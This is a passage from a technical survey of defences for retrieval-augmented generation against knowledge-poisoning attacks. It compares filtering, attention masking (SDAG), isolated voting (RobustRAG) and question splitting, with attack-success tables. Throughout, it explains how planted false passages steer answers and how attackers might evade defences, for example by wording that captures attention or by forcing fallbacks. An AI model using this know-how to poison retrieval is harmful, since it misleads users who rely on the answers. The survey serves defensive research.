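| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 82.2 → 84.1 | 45.1 → 74.9 | 32.7 → 72.3 |

When all the passages were false, the final check rejected the evidence every time, so those results measure the fallback. Eletter and colleagues explain that MIRAGE scores above the no-retrieval baseline in this test because its fallback prompt includes an instruction to avoid speculation. The fallback works well for these questions because the models can answer most of them without retrieval. It would be of little use for questions about recent news. The final check also rejected 12.8% of the clean evidence.

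The perfect rejection rate may be partly due to how the test was built. With all passages false, removing the two-website rule cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 78 to 57, while removing the limit on contradictions cut it only to 74. This is odd, because changing the facts in a passage shouldn't change how many websites the evidence comes from. However, the instructions for writing the false passages forbade web addresses, and MIRAGE counts all passages without an address as one unknown site. If the false versions also lost the addresses stored with the originals, the two-website rule would have rejected them whatever they claimed.

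The false passages were also uncoordinated, because a language model altered each one separately. Their errors often conflicted, whereas an attacker would make them agree. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated false claims may look trustworthy.

On the Tabei question, MIRAGE has an advantage over *ReliabilityRAG*. It would keep "Tabei was born in Miharu", which is a valid claim even though it doesn't answer the question, because it keeps unsupported claims if nothing contradicts them. But it would also keep "The first woman to climb Everest was born in Sapporo". The two sentences share only three of the shorter one's five words, or 60%, just below the 62% that MIRAGE requires before it compares them. Lowering that threshold wouldn't be enough, because the contradiction depends on a third fact, that Tabei was the first woman to climb Everest, and MIRAGE compares claims only two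 at a time.

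## Can passages be kept apart inside the model instead of in separate calls?

Separate calls keep a malicious passage away from the honest ones, but they also prevent the model from reading the honest passages together. Another approach puts all the passages into one prompt and restricts which parts of it can influence one another inside the model. The answer can then draw on every passage with only one call.

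The restriction applies to attention. At every layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's representation, in proportion to computed weights. The model's encoding of a passage therefore depends on the text before it in the prompt. If the Fuji passage comes before an honest passage about Everest, the claim about Fuji can affect how the model represents the Everest passage.

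### Masking one passage from another

In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) block this influence with an attention mask, which controls which other tokens each token may draw on. They call the method Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG). The table shows the mask for a prompt with two passages. Each row shows what one part of the text may draw on, and a dash marks later text, which these models can never draw on.

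| | Instruction | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Passage 2 | yes | **blocked** | yes | – | – |
| Question | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With two passages, the blocked cell is the only difference from ordinary attention. The number of blocked cells rises to 45 with ten passages, one for each pair. A malicious passage 1 can no longer change how the model encodes passage 2, but the model still draws on it directly when writing the answer. It can also affect the answer indirectly through the question, which the model encodes using all the passages that come before it.

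The model can still answer the Tabei question with the mask in place. It has to encode passage B, which gives Tabei's birthplace, without the information that she climbed Everest. But the question and answer tokens can attend to both passages, so the model can get Tabei's name from passage A and use it to find her birthplace in B.

### Why there is no certificate

RobustRAG can certify an answer because most of its calls never contain the attacker's text and each call has limited influence on the result. SDAG generates a single answer, and every token of that answer can draw on the malicious passage. The weight that a token gives to an earlier token c is

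e^(s_c) / Σ e^(s_j),

where s_c is a relevance score and the sum runs over all the tokens it may draw on. The weights add up to one, but one passage can take almost all of the total. As a simplified illustration, suppose ten passages have equal scores and each receives a tenth of the weight. If the attacker finds wording that raises the malicious passage's score by 5, its share becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%.

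The mask gives a narrower guarantee that the malicious passage can't change how the model represents the honest passages, except by shifting their position in the prompt. This doesn't protect the answer, because the model still combines those representations with the malicious one to produce it. The mask also can't resolve the tie between Miharu and Sapporo, because no method that relies on the text alone can.

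### Results under attack

Dekel and colleagues tested SDAG with Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Three retrievers searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. GPT-4o wrote the false passages using the PoisonedRAG method. They put a single false passage at the end of the list, next to the question, but placed two or three at random. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

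The table gives results for Llama-8B with ten passages and E5, the most effective of the retrievers. Each cell shows undefended RAG first, then SDAG.

| Malicious passages | Dataset | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HotpotQA | 18% → 26% | 66% → 28% |
| 1 | TriviaQA | 57% → 74% | 41% → 11% |
| 1 | Natural Questions | 35% → 37% | 36% → 10% |
| 2 | HotpotQA | 11% → 17% | 77% → 50% |
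| 2 | TriviaQA | 47% → 59% | 55% → 27% |
| 2 | Natural Questions | 27% → 28% | 47% → 24% |
| 3 | HotpotQA | 7% → 10% | 82% → 67% |
| 3 | TriviaQA | 37% → 41% | 66% → 49% |
| 3 | Natural Questions | 20% → 20% | 55% → 43% |

SDAG works well against one malicious passage but much less well against three out of ten. With three malicious passages on Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 43% for SDAG and 20% for RAGDefender, the filter from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*. Using both lowered the rate to 14%, but accuracy was 34%, compared with 38% for RAGDefender alone.

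Dekel and colleagues didn't compare SDAG with RobustRAG. With one malicious passage, SDAG reduced attack success by about as much as RobustRAG did in Quan and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, but the two papers used different questions and malicious passages. As with RobustRAG, more attacks succeeded on the multi-hop questions.

The size of SDAG's benefit is less certain than the table suggests. In the main results, attacks on Llama-8B with SDAG succeeded 17% of the time, using five passages on Natural Questions. Runs with the same stated settings had success rates of 25% in an experiment on sampling temperature and 27% in one on the position of the malicious passage. Without a defence, the rate was 41% in the main results and 45% in the position experiment, so SDAG reduced it by 24 points in the first and 18 in the second.

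#### Where the protection comes from

Much of SDAG's protection must come from something other than the cause Dekel and colleagues mainly give, which is that it stops a malicious passage from harming the model's representations of honest ones. In their main test the malicious passage came last, where it could not have affected those representations even without the mask. In the position test, with ten passages on Natural Questions, SDAG still lowered the attack success rate by 17 to 23 points across the three models when the malicious passage came last, compared with 19 to 33 points when it came first.

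One possible explanation is that the mask changes how the model distributes attention across the passages as it generates the answer. *APE* (2025), a method for encoding texts in parallel, is based on the observation that ordinary encoding concentrates attention on nearby text, while parallel encoding spreads it more evenly across the texts. A similar effect in SDAG would weaken a malicious passage placed next to the question. Another is that under ordinary attention, a malicious passage at the end is more effective because its encoding can draw on the honest passages before it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

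#### Other models and attackers

The mask also helped a larger model. With Llama-70B and ten passages, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 52% to 19%, but accuracy rose only from 27% to 29%. The model seems to have replaced most of the attacker's answers with other wrong answers. With Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 81% to 27% and accuracy stayed at 34%. That test excluded questions where the model hadn't finished reasoning within 512 tokens.

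Giving attackers more information made little difference. In one test, GPT-4o saw the honest passages and wrote a false one that overlapped with them. In another, it saw SDAG's previous answer and could revise the false passage to contradict it. With five passages, these attacks succeeded about 18% and 17% of the time, roughly the same as in the main results. Choosing the false passage most similar to the honest ones was more effective, at 23%. None of these attackers used the model's weights to search for wording that the model would attend to strongly when answering, which is the obvious way to attack a mask. The tests also used only false facts, so they don't show whether SDAG resists instructions embedded in passages.

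### What passages lose when they can't draw on each other

Dekel and colleagues measured how the mask affects accuracy on multi-hop questions when no text is malicious. They gave the models 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each with only the passages needed to answer it, which were always at least two. The mask lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% for Llama-8B, from 78% to 75% for Qwen-7B and from 79% to 73% for Mistral-7B. These losses are moderate, but a real search also returns passages that don't help, and the paper doesn't report accuracy with such passages included and no malicious text.

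Research on making models faster suggests that the loss can be much larger. Fusion-in-Decoder, which predates SDAG, was introduced in 2020 and encodes passages separately in one part of the model and combines the results in another, but most current language models don't have this architecture. Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, applied essentially the same mask as SDAG to a version of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy on two multi-hop datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, and on two made up mainly of single-hop questions.

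| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, no RAG training | 62.0% | 68.4% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| Ordinary attention, RAG training | 73.2% | 74.8% | 61.5% | 75.8% |
| Mask, not trained with it | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.3% | 66.5% |
| Mask, trained with it | 72.2% | 72.3% | 60.4% | 75.1% |

Ma and colleagues are inconsistent about which of the first two versions they used for the third row. Either way, the mask lowered scores by 19 to 33 points on the multi-hop datasets and by 9 to 13 on the others. Their prompts contained retrieved passages, helpful or not, which may be why they measured a much larger loss on HotpotQA than Dekel and colleagues.

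The type of multi-hop question matters too. *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (Ratner, Levine and colleagues, 2022) used a similar mask to let models read more text than they were built for. On HotpotQA, the mask helped with comparisons but hurt on chains like the Tabei question. This makes sense because a comparison names both of its subjects, so the model can recognise the relevant facts in each passage without reading the other, which it can't do in a chain. The models are now several generations old, and each window held two passages instead of one. *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (2023) also found that such windows worsened step-by-step reasoning on HotpotQA, although its windows contained worked examples, not retrieved passages.

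#### Training the model to work with the mask

Training recovers most of the loss. Ma and colleagues trained their model with the mask, using general instructions and 20,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They report a remaining gap of 1% or less, but their figures show a gap of 2.5 points on HotpotQA, which wasn't in the training data.

Dekel and colleagues brought all three models back to at least their accuracy without the mask by training them on only 1,000 HotpotQA questions with one GPU. Llama-8B rose from 71% to 92%, compared with 78% with ordinary attention. This comparison favours the mask, because the model with ordinary attention had no such training and might also have improved.

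Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, found that the recovery doesn't always carry over to other tasks. In a collection of long-text tests, Ma and colleagues' trained model scored 34.3 on questions about several documents, while the original model with ordinary attention scored 42.1. The trained model was especially bad at finding information at the start of a block, such as a paragraph's number. This could matter in RAG, because the start of a passage often names its subject.

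Li and colleagues instead trained the masked model to imitate the same model with ordinary attention, and put four special tokens at the start of each block. They tested four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on multi-hop questions about long conversations. Their trained models scored 1 to 3 points lower than ordinary attention, while an earlier method of separate encoding without training scored 9 to 20 points lower.

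The mask looks promising for multi-evidence questions, but these results all come from tests without an attack. Dekel and colleagues tested attacks, but on models without the extra training. That training teaches a model to find and use facts in separately encoded passages, which might help a malicious passage as much as an honest one.

### Speed

SDAG makes one call with the same text as undefended RAG, so it avoids the repeated prompts and extra answers of isolated calls. With masking, a passage's keys and values no longer depend on the other passages, so a server can compute them once and reuse them for later questions. Dekel and colleagues give no timings for SDAG, but in other work on masks, Ma and colleagues measured the time until the first token of the answer with all passages' keys and values already stored. It fell from 330 to 27 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of input, and from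 3.6 seconds to 45 milliseconds for 32,000 tokens.

Those savings depend on the same passages being retrieved again, which is more likely with a fixed collection of documents than with fresh web pages. *CacheSmith* (2026) notes that a small set of popular passages tends to account for many retrievals. In SDAG, the model also uses the instruction when it processes each passage, so a stored copy is exact only for prompts that begin with the same instruction. Li and colleagues measured a smaller gain, apparently without stored passages. Their mask reduced the wait from 0.51 to 0.45 seconds for about 8,000 tokens and from 7.0 to 3.8 seconds for about 64,000.

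Storing passages separately doesn't make a system robust, because many newer methods restore the influence between passages to improve accuracy. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) presents almost the same mask as a way to save time and attributes the drop in quality to the missing attention between passages. According to *SIFT* (2026), one established remedy, CacheBlend, recomputes about 20% of the tokens with the other passages in context. *CacheRepair* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains a small additional network to predict how each passage's keys and values would have differed if the model had read the passages together.

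Wang and colleagues tested this network on four datasets, three of them multi-hop. Its largest version raised F1, which measures overlap with the right answer, by 2 to 26 points over plain reuse, and was still 1.7 to 4.6 times as fast as processing the whole prompt. But the network passes information from earlier passages to later ones, which SDAG blocks. An operator who wants that protection has to keep the mask and recover the lost accuracy through training.

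### Access to the model

SDAG requires control over the attention mask, so it works only with models that the operator can run or modify. An API that only accepts and returns text doesn't offer that control, which is why Dekel and colleagues tested only open models. Instructing the model in the prompt to treat the passages separately isn't a substitute, because the model would still attend to earlier passages when processing later ones. RobustRAG's voting and keyword methods and *ReliabilityRAG* work with both open and closed models.

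## Can the question be split so that each part needs one passage?

Grouping, filtering and masking change how a model reads the passages but don't split the user's question. Xiang and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, splitting a multi-hop question into single-hop parts and running RobustRAG on each. A single passage could then be enough to answer each part.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) probably goes too far in claiming that the isolated answers to whole HotpotQA questions are always "I don't know". RobustRAG still answered 42% to 67% of HotpotQA questions correctly when Quan and colleagues combined two kinds of malicious passage.

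### Two searches for one question

The Tabei question splits into a climber question, "Who was the first woman to climb Mount Everest?", and a birthplace question, "In which town was Junko Tabei born?" The system can write the birthplace question only after answering the climber question. Each question gets its own search. Suppose each search returns ten passages, one of them malicious, and RobustRAG uses keyword aggregation with its default settings.

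| | Climber question | Birthplace question |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 7 give Junko Tabei | 5 give Miharu |
| Malicious answers | 1 gives another climber | 1 gives Sapporo |
| Abstentions | 2 | 4 |
| Threshold μ | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Name that survives | Junko Tabei | Miharu |

This breaks the tie between Miharu and Sapporo, because the second search uses Tabei's name and can find other pages that give her birthplace. Each fact then has more genuine passages supporting it than the attacker controls.

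The attacker's old passage also becomes less useful. It doesn't name the climber, so a model reading it alone should abstain on both parts. The attacker has to write a new passage, but can now choose which of the two searches to target.

Splitting doesn't help if only one honest page gives the birthplace. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) found a similar limit in tests of AI agents for security work. Retrieving from several sources greatly reduced how often the agents adopted false content, as long as correct documents were also available. This defence failed when the attacker had written all or nearly all of the available text.

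### How well systems split questions

Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, have a language model write up to five sub-questions before the system searches. It then searches with each sub-question and the original question, pools the results, and keeps the ten passages that a reranking model scores as most relevant to the original question. On MultiHop-RAG, the method raised the share of questions with at least one needed passage in the top ten from 78.1% to 87.2%. On HotpotQA, it raised F1 from 31.3 to 35.0.

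The language model nearly always wrote five sub-questions, although about two thirds of the HotpotQA questions need only two facts. Writing the sub-questions in advance works well for a comparison, such as whether Mars or Venus has more moons, because the question names both planets. It works less well for a chain, such as where the first woman to climb Everest was born, because the system can't search for Junko Tabei by name until it has identified her. The reranking model may also discard a page about Miharu, her birthplace, because the page seems to have little to do with Everest.

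Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, have the model write one sub-question at a time:

1. The system searches for the original question. A decision model, a small language model trained to answer yes or no, judges whether the top ten passages contain everything needed. If they do, the main model answers immediately.
2. Otherwise, the main model writes a sub-question that names everything it asks about.
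3. The system retrieves ten passages for it, the decision model selects the relevant ones, and the main model answers from at most five passages.
4. The system adds the sub-question and its answer to a table. The main model sees this table and the original question, but no passages, when it writes the next sub-question.
5. When the decision model judges that the table is sufficient, the main model gives the final answer from it. If that hasn't happened after six steps, the system goes back to the original question and answers it directly from retrieved passages.

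Kang and Li tested this on MuSiQue, whose questions chain two to four facts. One asks where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed his band. The system must find that the performer is Kevin Drew and that his band formed in Toronto before it can look for the bus station. A search with the original wording returns pages about greyhound dogs and a person named Darling. The table shows how often the main model received every passage it needed.

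| Facts in the chain | Ordinary retrieval | *DeFT-RAG* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 76% |
| 3 | 7% | 46% |
| 4 | 1% | 18% |

The 7% for three-fact questions matters for every defence that starts from a single search, because better grouping or masking can't connect passages that the search never returned. With GPT-4o-mini, splitting the question raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 41.2% to 62.9%. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose only from 79.9% to 87.4%, which fits the earlier evidence that many of those questions don't need two passages.

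Sub-questions must name their subjects because a search for "that sea" or "the performer" may find nothing useful. *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) identifies unclear names in sub-questions as a cause of broken reasoning chains. On questions that compare two films through their directors, *DeFT-RAG* sometimes generated a sub-question about the birth date of "the director of" a film before finding out who directed it. In that group of questions, 38% of such nested sub-questions got no answer, compared with 4% of sub-questions about a single relation.

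*PAR²-RAG* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. A planner writes several searches at the start to gather a broad set of passages. The system then answers from this set, checks whether the evidence is sufficient, and searches again if it isn't. The broad start is meant to prevent an early mistake from steering all the later searches. With GPT-4.1, PAR²-RAG answered 61.5% of 500 MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 49.8% for IRCoT, an older method that alternates between reasoning and searching. PAR²-RAG found all the required documents for 46% of the questions.

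Stronger models and longer searches help only somewhat. GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting reached 68.3% accuracy on MuSiQue. In a smaller test, accuracy rose from 61% with three steps to 68% with seven, then fell to 63% with ten.

### Adding isolation

These systems let the main model read each step's passages together, so none of the results above measures robustness to an attacker. Searches of recent preprints found no experiment that splits questions and isolates the passages for each part, or that adds RobustRAG's kind of isolation to a multi-step search agent. The closest work they found is *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which defends RAG against poisoning by controlling the flow of information in a multi-agent pipeline.

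Search agents, which choose their own searches as they work, could benefit from such a defence. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) describes agents that process unverified web text without human oversight as highly susceptible to poisoned documents. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), the research system Co-STORM added the attacker's text to its knowledge base every time it retrieved a targeted page. How often it retrieved the page varied, partly because it wrote different searches on each run.

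Isolation would be easier in *DeFT-RAG* because the main model writes each new sub-question from short answers and never receives the earlier passages. An instruction hidden in a passage could affect the next search only if it became part of an answer. *PAR²-RAG* carries all the passages forward, so an instruction in one of them could influence every later step.

Replacing *DeFT-RAG*'s answering call with RobustRAG wouldn't be enough to defend it, because the decision model reads up to ten passages in one request and a malicious passage could influence which of the others it keeps. The model also passes on an average of only 2.1 to 2.4 passages per step, too few for the benign passages to form a majority if one is malicious. A defended version would have to assess each passage separately and keep more of those that repeat the same fact.

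The two shortcuts also need protection. The false Sapporo passage appears to answer the whole Tabei question, so it might lead the decision model in step 1 not to split the question. An attacker could also try to make the sub-questions fail until the system reaches its step limit and returns to the original question. In both cases the main model would read the passages together.

### How errors compound

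A chain is only right if all its parts are. With Mistral-7B and keyword aggregation, RobustRAG's certifiable accuracy on RealtimeQA was 38%. If two parts each had that certifiable accuracy and their results were independent, both would pass for

0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 0.14,

or about 14% of questions. Three parts would pass for about 5%. This is an illustration, not a measurement. Results for the two parts may be related, for instance because well-known people have more pages about every aspect of their lives. If the same questions passed on both parts, the figure could be as high as 38%, and if different ones passed, it could be zero. Under independence, certifying half of all two-part questions would require about 71% on each part.

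Limiting the attacker to one malicious passage in total, instead of one per search, hardly improves the guarantee. The attacker can still choose which part of the question to attack, so both parts have to withstand a malicious passage.

Errors also compound when there is no attack, because every part must be answered correctly. RobustRAG answered 71% of RealtimeQA questions correctly without an attack. At that rate, it would get both parts of a two-part question right about half the time if the parts were independent. This is only a rough estimate, because real sub-questions may be easier or harder than RealtimeQA's questions about recent news.

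#### A certificate for the whole chain

Multiplying certifiable accuracies assumes that the birthplace question stays the same under attack. But the system writes that question using the answer to the climber question, which the attacker may be able to change. A certificate for the chain would have to cover the birthplace question produced by every answer that RobustRAG could return to the climber question.

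Let R₁ be the set of those answers. For each answer r in R₁, let R₂(r) be the set of possible answers to the birthplace question that the system would write after r. If the system returns the birthplace as its final answer, the guaranteed score is

τ = min M(s, a), over every r in R₁ and every s in R₂(r),

where M(s, a) is the score of the final answer s against the reference answer a, as before.

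Some variation in R₁ is harmless. "Junko Tabei" and "Tabei" are both right, but they can produce different sub-questions and different search results, so the procedure has to certify both. If R₁ also contains another climber, the system may return that climber's birthplace. The certificate then fails, even if every passage about her is accurate.

The number of cases can grow quickly. If three keywords are in between, the attacker can include or exclude each one, which gives eight possible keyword lists and up to eight different answers. The birthplace question would then need up to eight searches and eight certifications, and a third question in the chain would need up to 64 of each. Each search must also return the same honest passages when the system repeats it, which is easier to ensure in a fixed collection than on the live web.

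An attacker who can dictate the first answer can also make it an invented name and publish several pages about that person. Since no one else has written about that person, the attacker could control most of the next search's results, and the assumption that k' is small would no longer hold.

### More calls, some of them in sequence

With ten passages and keyword aggregation, each defended part of a split question takes eleven calls. The Tabei question would need 25 calls: 22 to answer its two parts, two to write the sub-questions and one to combine the answers. A split system without isolation would need five, and undefended RAG needs one. At the long-prompt price of 10.4 cents per defended question, the two parts would cost about 21 cents before the other three calls, compared with 2.4 cents for undefended RAG.

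The system can't search for the birthplace until it has the climber's name, so the user waits for seven rounds of generation. Each of the two parts takes three rounds (writing the question, answering it from each passage separately, and aggregating the answers), and the final answer takes one more. A comparison of Netflix's and Google's revenues needs fewer rounds because the system can look up both at once.

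Splitting takes time even without isolation. In Kang and Li's tests, *DeFT-RAG* took a median of 9.9 seconds, compared with 2.4 for ordinary RAG. Most of its average answering time went to the decision model, which handled one request at a time on one GPU. Using a faster hosted model reduced the median to 5.0 seconds. In Ammann and colleagues' system, generating the sub-questions took 16.7 seconds per question.

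Reusing answers can save some of this work. *DeFT-RAG* stored answers from earlier questions and could reuse one for 23.1% of the sub-questions on MuSiQue, which cut main-model calls by 12.9% without lowering accuracy. In a system under attack, though, a false stored answer would spread to every later question that needed the same fact.

### Questions that resist splitting

A question splits well if it needs a few facts, each with a short answer that several pages repeat. Comparing two named companies meets this condition. Comparing two films by the ages of their directors is harder, because it requires two chains of lookups, each from film to director to age. *DeFT-RAG* reached its step limit or repeated itself on 75 of 235 such questions.

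Comparing many passages also creates more chances for error. To find which of twenty companies grew fastest, a system needs twenty growth rates, and one wrong figure can change the answer. If each were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all twenty would be right only 36% of the time. Counting questions also require a complete list before the system can ask about each item. If the system overlooks one of Pakistan's highest mountains, it won't write a sub-question about that mountain.

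Synthesis questions may have no fixed set of parts. An analyst who wants Apple's sales for three years can ask for each year's figure separately. If the analyst wants to know why sales changed, the useful sub-questions depend on which explanations the sources offer, and those explanations may overlap or conflict. A table of short answers would leave out much of this detail. The sub-questions also determine what the final text covers, so a system could answer all of them correctly and still miss the main point.

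### Joining facts when building the index

Another way to fit the evidence into one passage is to combine facts before anyone asks a question. *IndexRAG* (Bao and Shi, 2026) does this while preparing the searchable collection, or index. A language model extracts facts and names from each document. For each name that appears in two to ten documents, the model reads related facts from up to five of them and writes new statements connecting those facts. If one document says that Henry Edwards directed the film *Aylwin* and another gives his birthplace, the model can write that the director of *Aylwin* was born in Weston-super-Mare.

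The system stores these joined facts alongside those from individual documents. At question time it needs one search and one model call, and retrieval takes about as long as in ordinary RAG. Average F1 on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue rose from 47.1 to 51.7. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, joined facts raised exact-match accuracy by 5.7 points for questions that chain facts together, but by only 0.2 points for comparisons that need two chains. The gains also shrink with more hops and are negligible at four, which makes sense because each joined fact connects documents through just one shared name.

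For the Tabei question, the index might contain the statement that the first woman to climb Everest was born in Miharu. An isolated call could then answer the whole question. But the model that wrote the statement read several sources together, so the process has the same weakness as undefended RAG at an earlier stage. If a poisoned page claimed that Tabei was born in Sapporo, the model could combine that claim with a genuine account of her climb. The resulting statement would match the user's question closely and no longer look like the attacker's text. Bao and Shi's main experiments don't include poisoned sources, so this risk is an inference from the design.

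One source can also affect several retrieved texts. *IndexRAG* gives the model ten texts, up to three of which are joined facts. A poisoned page could contribute to all three and also appear as its own text, so an attacker could control four of the ten by writing one page. Bao and Shi suggest recording the sources of each joined fact to guard against statements the model makes up. A defence could use the same records to group texts that share a source, so that the source could spoil only one isolated answer.

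The correct answer may still lack a majority. Because the model reads the sources for a name together, it may write only one statement that Tabei was born in Miharu, even if five pages support it. Miharu then ties with the attacker's answer, Sapporo, at one vote each. To count the repeated evidence as several votes, the system would have to write that statement several times, each time from different sources.
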